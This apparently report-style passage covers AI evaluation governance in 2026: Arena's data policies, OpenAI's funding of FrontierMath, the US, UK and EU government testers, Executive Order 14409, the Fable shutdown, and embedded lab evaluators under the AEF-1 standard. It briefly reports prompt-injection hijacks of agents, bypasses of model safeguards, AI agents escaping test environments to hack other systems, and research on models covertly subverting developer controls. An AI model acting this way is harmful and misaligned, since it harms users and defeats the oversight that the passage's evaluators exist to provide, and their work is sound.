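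Arena's official rules now also give developers access to data. The 2024 rules let a developer with an unreleased model receive up to 20% of the votes from its test. Under the current rules, Arena shares conversations with such developers "to help them improve their models", with no stated limit. Arena also keeps some discretion over how often it shows each model. The April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explicitly allowed it to show new and leading models more often. The current text drops that example but still permits adjustments for "overall user experience". Arena says it reweights the votes so that unequal sampling does not bias the scores. This would protect the ranking but would not equalise the data that labs receive.

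When Arena announced the October funding, it said the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that it had begun to take on this role. It also launched a ranking of how often models take actions that users did not request, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely report that they have finished a task. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the first version, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Arena, which sells services to labs, was thus starting to grade their safety under its own rules.

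### How OpenAI paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures progress in AI, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written the test's problems, nearly all of which Epoch kept unpublished. At first the best models solved about 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25.2%. OpenAI used this result in its marketing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The public learned at about the same time that OpenAI had paid for the test.

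The terms came out a month later. In January 2025 a contractor complained in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that most contributors had believed only Epoch would hold the problems and run the test. Epoch AI then gave its own account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch would withhold. Epoch was still finalising that set, so this safeguard was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score.

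The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it as the sponsor. Epoch asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement, which is why the public heard so late. The restriction doesn't explain why many contributors were unaware, because Epoch acknowledged that the contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying.

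OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of mathematical reasoning in AI. There is no public evidence that it broke this promise, but outsiders could not check. A lab can also benefit without training on the problems, by running several versions of a model on them and releasing the one that scores highest. The same selection inflated scores in the Arena. The contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems to check its models, but offered no proof.

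Because OpenAI owns the 300 problems, Epoch also needs its written permission to share them with anyone else. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the result, but an outside expert who wanted to check them for errors would need consent from OpenAI, whose own models the test measures.

Epoch promised to disclose sponsors and data access publicly in future, and to tell contributors about them before they start work. Evaluators have since written disclosure rules for the wider field in a standard called AEF-1. Epoch continued to take OpenAI's money. OpenAI commissioned harder problems, and Epoch added a fourth tier of 50 problems designed as short research projects. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a contributor to that tier, describes the benchmark as funded by OpenAI.

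Epoch can still test unfamiliar systems from developers other than OpenAI without showing those developers the problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how it did this in 2026 with a mathematics system. Epoch's staff typed in the problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers could not see the problems or watch the system work. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems that Epoch had not published, but this score is hard to compare with earlier ones because the system had no limit on how much computing it could use.

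### Which problems a charter could have prevented

Any popular public test would have some of the Arena's faults. Its users are self-selected and not typical. One released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Researchers have also shown that dishonest voters can identify the anonymous models and vote for a favourite. Labs will try to raise any score that customers and journalists watch, even if a neutral organisation runs the test. FrontierMath has the same problem, since a lab that never saw the questions could still hire mathematicians to write similar ones.

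Other faults came from decisions the organisers could have made differently. Arena let labs keep bad scores private and retired models without announcing it. Epoch signed a contract that gave OpenAI ownership of the test and control over whether its role was disclosed. A charter could have forbidden all of this, but it would not have provided funding. Epoch says it approached several possible funders before agreeing to the contract with OpenAI, so a rule against such contracts might have meant a smaller FrontierMath or none at all.

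Two things explain the gains from Arena data: the site's popularity, which gives labs a reason to train for the test, and its policies, which determine which labs get the most data to train on. If every developer received the same data, scores might still become a worse measure of general ability, but the largest labs would have less of an advantage.

Publishing every private score would be the simplest reform, though critics would likely object that labs would stop submitting unreleased models. Arena could do without some of those tests, because it can add a model to the public ranking without a private trial once the lab sells access to it. The lab would lose early feedback, and Arena would lose some revenue.

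## Government institutes in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Governments also test AI models, and they fund the work from taxes, so their testers don't need to win or keep labs as customers. The main government testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce, the AI Security Institute in Britain's technology ministry, and the European Commission's AI Office. Only the Commission can legally compel a lab to open a model for testing. The American and British institutes need the labs' agreement, and politicians control both institutes' budgets, leadership and publications.

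### How CAISI tests models

The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it their major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, Insurance Journal reported, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit President Trump's AI policy. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

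When CAISI announced the new agreements, it said that developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI can also test in classified settings and bring in specialists from other agencies.

The public sees little of this work. The 2024 agreements did not provide for publishing results and did not cover every frontier company, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The few results CAISI published show what its tests involve.

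In December 2024 the American and British institutes reported on OpenAI's o1 model. The American team gave o1 a public set of 40 hacking exercises. The model solved 45% of them, four more exercises than the best earlier model in the comparison, which solved 35%. The testers warned that they had limited time and resources, so another team might have got the model to perform better.

In 2025, CAISI's staff tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. They found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a trick that made the agent follow an attacker's instructions. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A public test with fixed questions could not have found them, because the testers had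 to explore how the product worked.

CAISI's most prominent report, in September 2025, compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with American ones. CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read during an ordinary task, and counted how often the agent obeyed them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 12 times as often as agents built on the American models. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so CAISI did not need the company's permission. The Commerce Secretary presented the report as proof that American AI dominates. The measurements may well be right, but a government that publishes detailed criticism of a foreign rival and little about its own companies gives readers a lopsided picture.

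CAISI is also very small for the job. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress has never written the center into law, so an administration can rename, reorganise or close it. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST has also started a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data.

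### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after officials became alarmed by the hacking ability of Mythos, an Anthropic model. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and his former AI adviser, David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to PBS, Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

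The draft executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Industry representatives argued that this would slow their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and the signed order cut the period to 30 days. The companies facing review thus influenced its length, though some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

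The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a review in four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government measures the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides whether it passes the threshold.
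3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with anyone else outside the company.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

Every step is voluntary. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licence or permit for new models. It also gives no criteria for a bad result, so a developer could take part, learn that its model was dangerous and release it anyway. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen would fall outside the review.

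The order gave most of the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. Commerce, which already had a testing centre, CAISI, got only a consulting role through NIST. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI already did, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Officials, including the National Cyber Director, also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its reviews while they carried out the order. CAISI could still test models and share the findings inside the government.

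That pause looked temporary, but CAISI was still not publishing in November. The new review has been no more open. The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not release it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is unclassified and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The administration later previewed the framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. The White House had still not done so on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

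Classifying the test questions is reasonable, but hiding the procedure is harder to justify. A small developer cannot prepare for a review when only its largest competitors have read the rules. Outsiders also cannot tell how many models the government has reviewed, how long the reviews took or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

The Congressional Research Service identifies other gaps. Developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new funding. Collecting secret details of many labs' models in federal systems would also create an attractive target for hackers, a form of the single point of failure.

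The Federation of American Scientists earlier complained that the NSA both writes the standard and applies it, and has now proposed a solution. In the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and officials with security clearance would still make the final decision.

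This would give the NSA a competent second opinion and make technical errors easier to catch. It would help less against political pressure. The Defense Department pays for the research centres, so they could have a strong reason not to embarrass it even if they were completely independent of the labs.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has the largest testing programme of any government body. It has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading labs. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models.

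The institute tests models in several ways. Automated tests put thousands of questions or tasks to a model. In longer exercises, the model works as an agent, using software tools to attempt a task such as breaking into a simulated company network. Specialists also spend hours or days trying to defeat safeguards by hand. In other studies, volunteers attempt a task with or without an AI model, which shows how much the model helps. The institute has published Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, so other evaluators can use and check it.

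These methods require more access than a public subscription gives. To measure a dangerous ability, the institute wants a version of the model that does not refuse requests. To test safeguards efficiently, it wants to know how they work and to switch some of them off, so that it can see which layer stopped an attack. OpenAI has given it a model without refusals, unpublished details of its safeguards and the reasoning of the software that monitors users. Giving this access means sharing secrets, and a lab can refuse because no British law obliges it to cooperate.

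The institute's test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, shows how much good access can reveal and how a small fault in access can spoil a result. On the institute's hardest set of separate hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 71% of the time and Mythos about 69%. The margins of error were around eight points, so the test could not show which was better. Both did much better than the previous generation.

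The institute also tested GPT-5.5 in a simulated corporate network. Taking over the network required 32 steps in sequence, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos had succeeded in 3 of 10. The results show that both models could carry out a long attack without a person directing each step, but not that either could take over a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders.

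The institute then tested GPT-5.5's safeguards. In six hours, its specialists found one way past them that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but a configuration fault in the new version it sent kept the institute from confirming that the final safeguards worked. The public therefore learned that the first safeguards had failed, but had only OpenAI's word that the changes were enough.

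The ministry that runs Britain's institute also wants AI companies to invest in the country, which is an obvious conflict of interest. In February 2025, ministers changed the institute's name from "AI Safety Institute" and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic the same day. This does not show that the ministry interfered with any finding. The institute has published unflattering results about companies whose investment the government was seeking, including that it could defeat the safeguards of every system it had tested. But ministers did decide which risks it would study, and the institute cannot publish unflattering results about risks it does not study.

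### The European Commission's powers and the international network

The evaluation duties in the European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers.

The European Commission normally begins by asking the company for documents. It can open an evaluation if these do not settle whether the company is complying, or if it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. The AI Act's scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission a formal alert. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, limit the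 model's availability or withdraw the model.

A company that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules for these models. The limit is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if turnover is below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. Companies can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

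These are the strongest formal powers any government evaluator has. They answer two of the five questions well, because a lab cannot veto access and a court can review the evaluator's decisions. But the Commission sells no product of its own and has to compete with the labs to hire testers. Its power to demand source code is useful only if it has people who know what to look for. The Act also focuses mainly on models on the EU market, while some of the most serious risks may come from models that a lab uses only internally.

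A first serious case may show where that boundary lies. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both labs how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption leaves the Commission no authority over this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could not examine a model until the lab sells it, even if the model became dangerous earlier.

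Since November 2024, ten governments, including these three, have tried to coordinate their testing through an international network of institutes. Other members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Kenya. In joint exercises, several institutes test the same model and compare their methods. In the first exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1, small differences in method changed the scores. Such differences also make labs' own figures hard to compare. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents.

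In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it. The network can agree on methods and share skills with governments that have few testers, but it cannot give an evaluator access to a lab, compel a member to share a classified finding, or publish what a member wants to withhold. Having several members does protect it somewhat against the failure of any one, since the British institute kept publishing after the American one had stopped.

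### Political control as a form of capture

An overseer can be independent of the industry and still serve the interests of whoever is in office. Events in the United States in 2026 gave this worry considerable support.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Insurance Journal reported that Burns was forced out just after he started, while the department said it decided to go in another direction while he was still joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July. NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head, according to MeriTalk, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

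Burns had worked at two of the labs that CAISI tests, so replacing him could be defended as protection against industry capture. But the department did not publicly give that reason, and it knew where he had worked when it chose him. Whatever the motive, each new director had reason to think that keeping the job depended on the administration's approval.

The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials have asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the center more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but officials have stopped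 the center from publishing its findings, which makes alterations much harder to detect.

Congress has traditionally protected some agencies from this kind of control by putting a commission in charge and limiting the President's power to dismiss its members. The Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns that protection. Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The President could legally remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a statutory limit the Court had upheld in 1935. Trump dismissed her in 2025 without alleging any of these grounds, and that September the Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case. The administration argued that the Constitution entitles the President to remove officials who exercise executive power, even when a statute restricts their removal.

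CAISI's director is an ordinary appointee in a department and has no such protection, so the case matters more for a future AI regulator. To the extent that the President has the power the administration claimed, Congress cannot make a regulator independent by giving its leaders fixed terms. Congress would have to rely on other protections, such as a legal duty to publish results or a right for outsiders to repeat the tests.

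### The pressure on releases in summer 2026

The administration took two AI models off the market ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, on 9 June. According to a source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government of its plans several times and heard no objection. On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, sent officials a report describing a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials.

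The next day, according to Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, citing a threat to national security that it would not explain. Anthropic did not comply, and that evening the White House imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had foreign users and employees, so it shut off access for everyone.

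Officials thought Anthropic was overconfident and had dismissed a real problem. Anthropic replied that the method was simple, worked on other companies' models and revealed no flaw in Fable's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the response was out of proportion because the researchers had asked the kind of questions people ask when defending a system.

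The government could have asked CAISI to repeat Amazon's test on Fable and rival models, and then published a summary. That would have helped settle the factual dispute. Instead, officials acted within a day, without a published standard, on a report from a company with its own commercial interests. One person familiar with the events told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". An official said any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

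The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised to give federal testers its frontier models before release and to assign staff to the government's concerns (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The promise was legally voluntary, but Anthropic had good reason to think that refusing would be expensive, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and another sudden shutdown could have frightened investors.

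Officials intervened a second time that summer over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that officials were also negotiating with labs over voluntary standards on when companies would release new models and who could use them at home and abroad. By September, Trump was asking the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration had not explained how it would check that they complied.

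Political control therefore had inconsistent effects. The same administration weakened its review at the industry's request, shut down one company's product overnight and later asked the industry to police itself. It was less predictable than a captured regulator, which usually favours the same party every time. A lab's best protection was good relations with the White House, and an evaluator whose findings could upset those relations would be under pressure from both the lab and the government.

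### What only a state can do

Defenders of government testing can answer that a private body depends on the labs' cooperation, and that only a state can order labs to give access and punish them if they refuse.

This is true, but so far it supports only the European system, because CAISI and the British institute have both depended on the labs' consent. The export controls on Fable show that the American government can stop a model, but it has no clear right to examine one, which is what an evaluator mainly needs.

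The argument from secrecy is stronger. A government can run classified tests and compare the results with intelligence about who might misuse the model. It also decides which private evaluators get security clearance and what they may see.

Governments also answer to voters, who cannot vote out a private coordinator that neglects a risk. From this point of view, political control is partly a virtue, because elected leaders ought to decide how much risk a country accepts and which dangers to study first. A board of experts that nobody could remove would have a different legitimacy problem.

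When CAISI stopped publishing, voters could no longer tell whether it was doing its job, and by August members of Congress were asking for an explanation. A sensible division of responsibility would leave priorities and decisions about release to elected politicians, and measurement to testers who must publish at least a summary by a fixed date. Politicians could then overrule a finding, but only openly. Some results would need to stay secret, and a congressional committee or a court could check those.

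### Proposals for an American regulator

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an analysis by the publication Transformer. They would leave stronger state laws in place.

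Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. From its first day, the agency would be able to block a model's release. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would also give the agency power over training.

| Proposal | Role of evaluators | Power over models |
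|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Government sets up evaluations, but without binding federal safety standards | Can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Evaluations come before a decision on approval | Advanced models need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Can block models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
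| Amodei's plan | Outside testing, and evaluators inside labs | Can block releases and risky training |

The most important difference is what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a lab would have to wait for approval, so delay would favour caution. But officials could also punish a company by holding up its model without announcing a reason. Under a power to block, the lab could go ahead unless the regulator acted in time. That limits favouritism, but a regulator with CAISI's present budget might miss the danger.

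A power to block a model also needs a standard for when to use it. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so a lab might not know in advance which result would stop its model, and a court would have little to judge the decision against. The dispute over Fable was partly of this kind.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in giving evaluators access, because testers inside a company could see models that it never intends to release. Labs have begun to admit some outside evaluators by agreement, but the Act would place government staff inside labs by law. It would also make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions, giving labs a financial reason to welcome thorough testing. Only one Republican backs the draft. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, whereas Fable went from release to shutdown in three days.

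Amodei's plan would have a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give evaluators time at a stage the June order does not cover, since its 30 days come just before a model leaves the company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, while Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international forum like the nuclear inspectorate. All three run companies with the lawyers and security staff to get through a demanding review, and critics worry that the rules would shut out smaller rivals. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The labs would also support regulation if they believed their own warnings, so their support does not prove him right, but it is a good reason to have someone else write the detailed rules.

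The FAA is a mixed precedent. Commercial flying became extremely safe under its supervision, but the agency has long let manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work because it lacks the staff and expertise to do it all. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and supervised it poorly. An AI regulator would face a larger gap in pay and knowledge between its staff and the companies', and would be similarly tempted to let the labs do the testing. The three congressional proposals would also place the regulator in the Commerce Department, where CAISI lost two directors in three months.

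## Evaluators embedded in the labs and the AI Evaluator Forum

In autumn 2026, while Congress was still debating who should test AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator can have nearly the same access as an employee, which makes it possible to study unreleased models, records of how the lab trained them, and the systems that monitor AI agents on the lab's network. Each lab chooses its evaluators and negotiates separately with each of them, and no central body organises the work.

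### The September pledges

Dario Amodei proposed the arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling on labs to slow down. He wanted every frontier company to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", as Gyges quotes him in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they were trained. Amodei suggested METR as an evaluator and compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for other labs.

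Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also publicly supported embedded evaluators that month.

The labs made a weaker promise to the government. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could do that without giving anyone the access an employee has. Mowshowitz points out that when OpenAI announced its programme in November, it presented the programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

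### What the labs allow

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports but kept the right to redact them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

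A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These terms are much more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December |
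| Access | Roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests and records |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but free computing, equipment and desks |
| Possible redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
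| Results it may not publish | None | Anything about internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The most serious restriction is that it cannot publish results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its testers, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. At least some people outside the company's management would therefore know. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they can see more than the agreement provides. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, so an unreasonable refusal would embarrass OpenAI.

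Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' controls. They will examine whether training encourages it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

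OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable. But under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks. But an employee's warning might never reach the public if OpenAI declined to confirm it, although Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined.

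METR will study OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It will look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the job looks a lot like contract work. The work is closer to the extra staffing that the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to outside scrutiny.

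Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR, 2026). OpenAI had already published seven principles for outside assessors in September, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw, because early publication would help attackers, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke a safety commitment.

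### Accenture's fee

Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. In September it announced a partnership in which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

This is an issuer-pays arrangement, and Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it had announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. A harsh report could therefore put that business at risk as well as the evaluation fee.

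Unlike METR, Accenture is big enough to staff a large programme quickly. Anthropic has also named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, as an evaluator, and is discussing the role with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Who can end the arrangement

No law gives any of these evaluators a right to stay. Transluce and Apollo have fixed terms. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Anthropic's commitment to METR has no announced end, but it is voluntary.

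However, the terms have improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a METR review that began under older rules, which let Anthropic veto the whole document. Anthropic requested no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a reader of a report published under such rules cannot tell whether the lab has blocked others.

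METR had obtained better terms for a pilot in February and March 2026, when it examined internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. However, they could withdraw without public notice at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, so the public would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn.

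### The AI Evaluator Forum and its standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is the closest thing embedded evaluators have to a common body. Its twelve members include METR, Transluce, CDT and Guidelight, which works on AI standards (Bak-Coleman, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, 2026). The forum's main product is AEF-1, a 19-page standard that sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The forum says METR adopted the standard early and applied it to the Frontier Risk Report.

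Evaluators complete a checklist at the end of the standard and can publish it with their results. Bak-Coleman quotes or describes these rules on independence:

- Section 2.2 says that the company under evaluation must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
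- Item 3 of section 2.4 covers shareholdings, including any stake that a competing lab owns in the evaluator.
- Item 5 asks whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the lab or one of its direct competitors.

On 18 September, six days after Altman's pledge, the Forum published an open letter with five conditions for embedded evaluation. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, as well as Kevin Frazier, who had proposed the benchmarking consortium in 2023. Many other signatories run organisations that evaluate AI, so they would gain work if labs followed their advice.

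1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
2. Labs should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and able to speak directly to the lab's board. Labs may redact only for a limited time and to protect critical interests, such as security or customers' information.
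4. Labs should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce meets part of the third condition, because Transluce can raise concerns directly with a board committee. It fails the fifth by Transluce's own account. The redaction clause is also broader than the letter allows, since "other non-public information" could cover almost anything. Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to meeting the letter's conditions. But Accenture's other business with Anthropic seems to conflict with the first condition, which rules out significant commercial ties.

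The Forum coordinates mainly by setting standards for evaluators' working conditions. Two evaluators could both follow AEF-1 and still use different tools or numbers of runs, so their scores would not be comparable. The checklist is a self-declaration, which falls short of accreditation. Publishing common conditions also helps evaluators negotiate access, because a lab that offers less has to explain why. But the Forum cannot assign an evaluator to a lab or make a lab grant access. If its members jointly refused poor terms, a lab could turn to an evaluator outside the Forum.

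### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed product of the new access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development. This is hard to study from outside because the evidence is mostly in a lab's private records.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which labs measure and sell the use of their models. METR used most of them to analyse data.

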